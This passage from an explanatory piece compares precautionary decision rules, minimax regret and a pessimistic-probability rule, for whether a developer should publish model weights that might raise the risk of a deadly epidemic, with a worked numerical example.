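Another precautionary rule is to make the choice whose greatest possible regret is smallest. If publishing causes an epidemic that would not otherwise have happened, the regret is nearly a million lives or more, while the regret from withholding a harmless model is 300. A developer following this rule would withhold the weights in all three rows. But the developer would also withhold almost any other model, however small the chance of disaster, and would switch to publishing if someone described an equally deadly epidemic that only the open model could have prevented. Carpenter and colleagues warn against deciding this way, writing that imagining the end of the world should not automatically lead to the most restrictive response.

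A more workable form of caution still uses probabilities but takes them from the pessimistic end of the credible range. In the example, publishing saves lives on balance if it raises the chance of the million-death epidemic by less than 0.03 percentage points. Suppose the developer's best estimate of the increase is 0.02 points, but credible estimates run from 0.001 to 0.1. Publishing would save a net 100 lives a year on the best estimate but cause a net 700 deaths a year on the highest, so a cautious developer would withhold the weights, or release them in tiers while it tried to narrow the range. It would need a defensible way to decide which estimates are credible, because otherwise one forecaster's extreme estimate could block every release.
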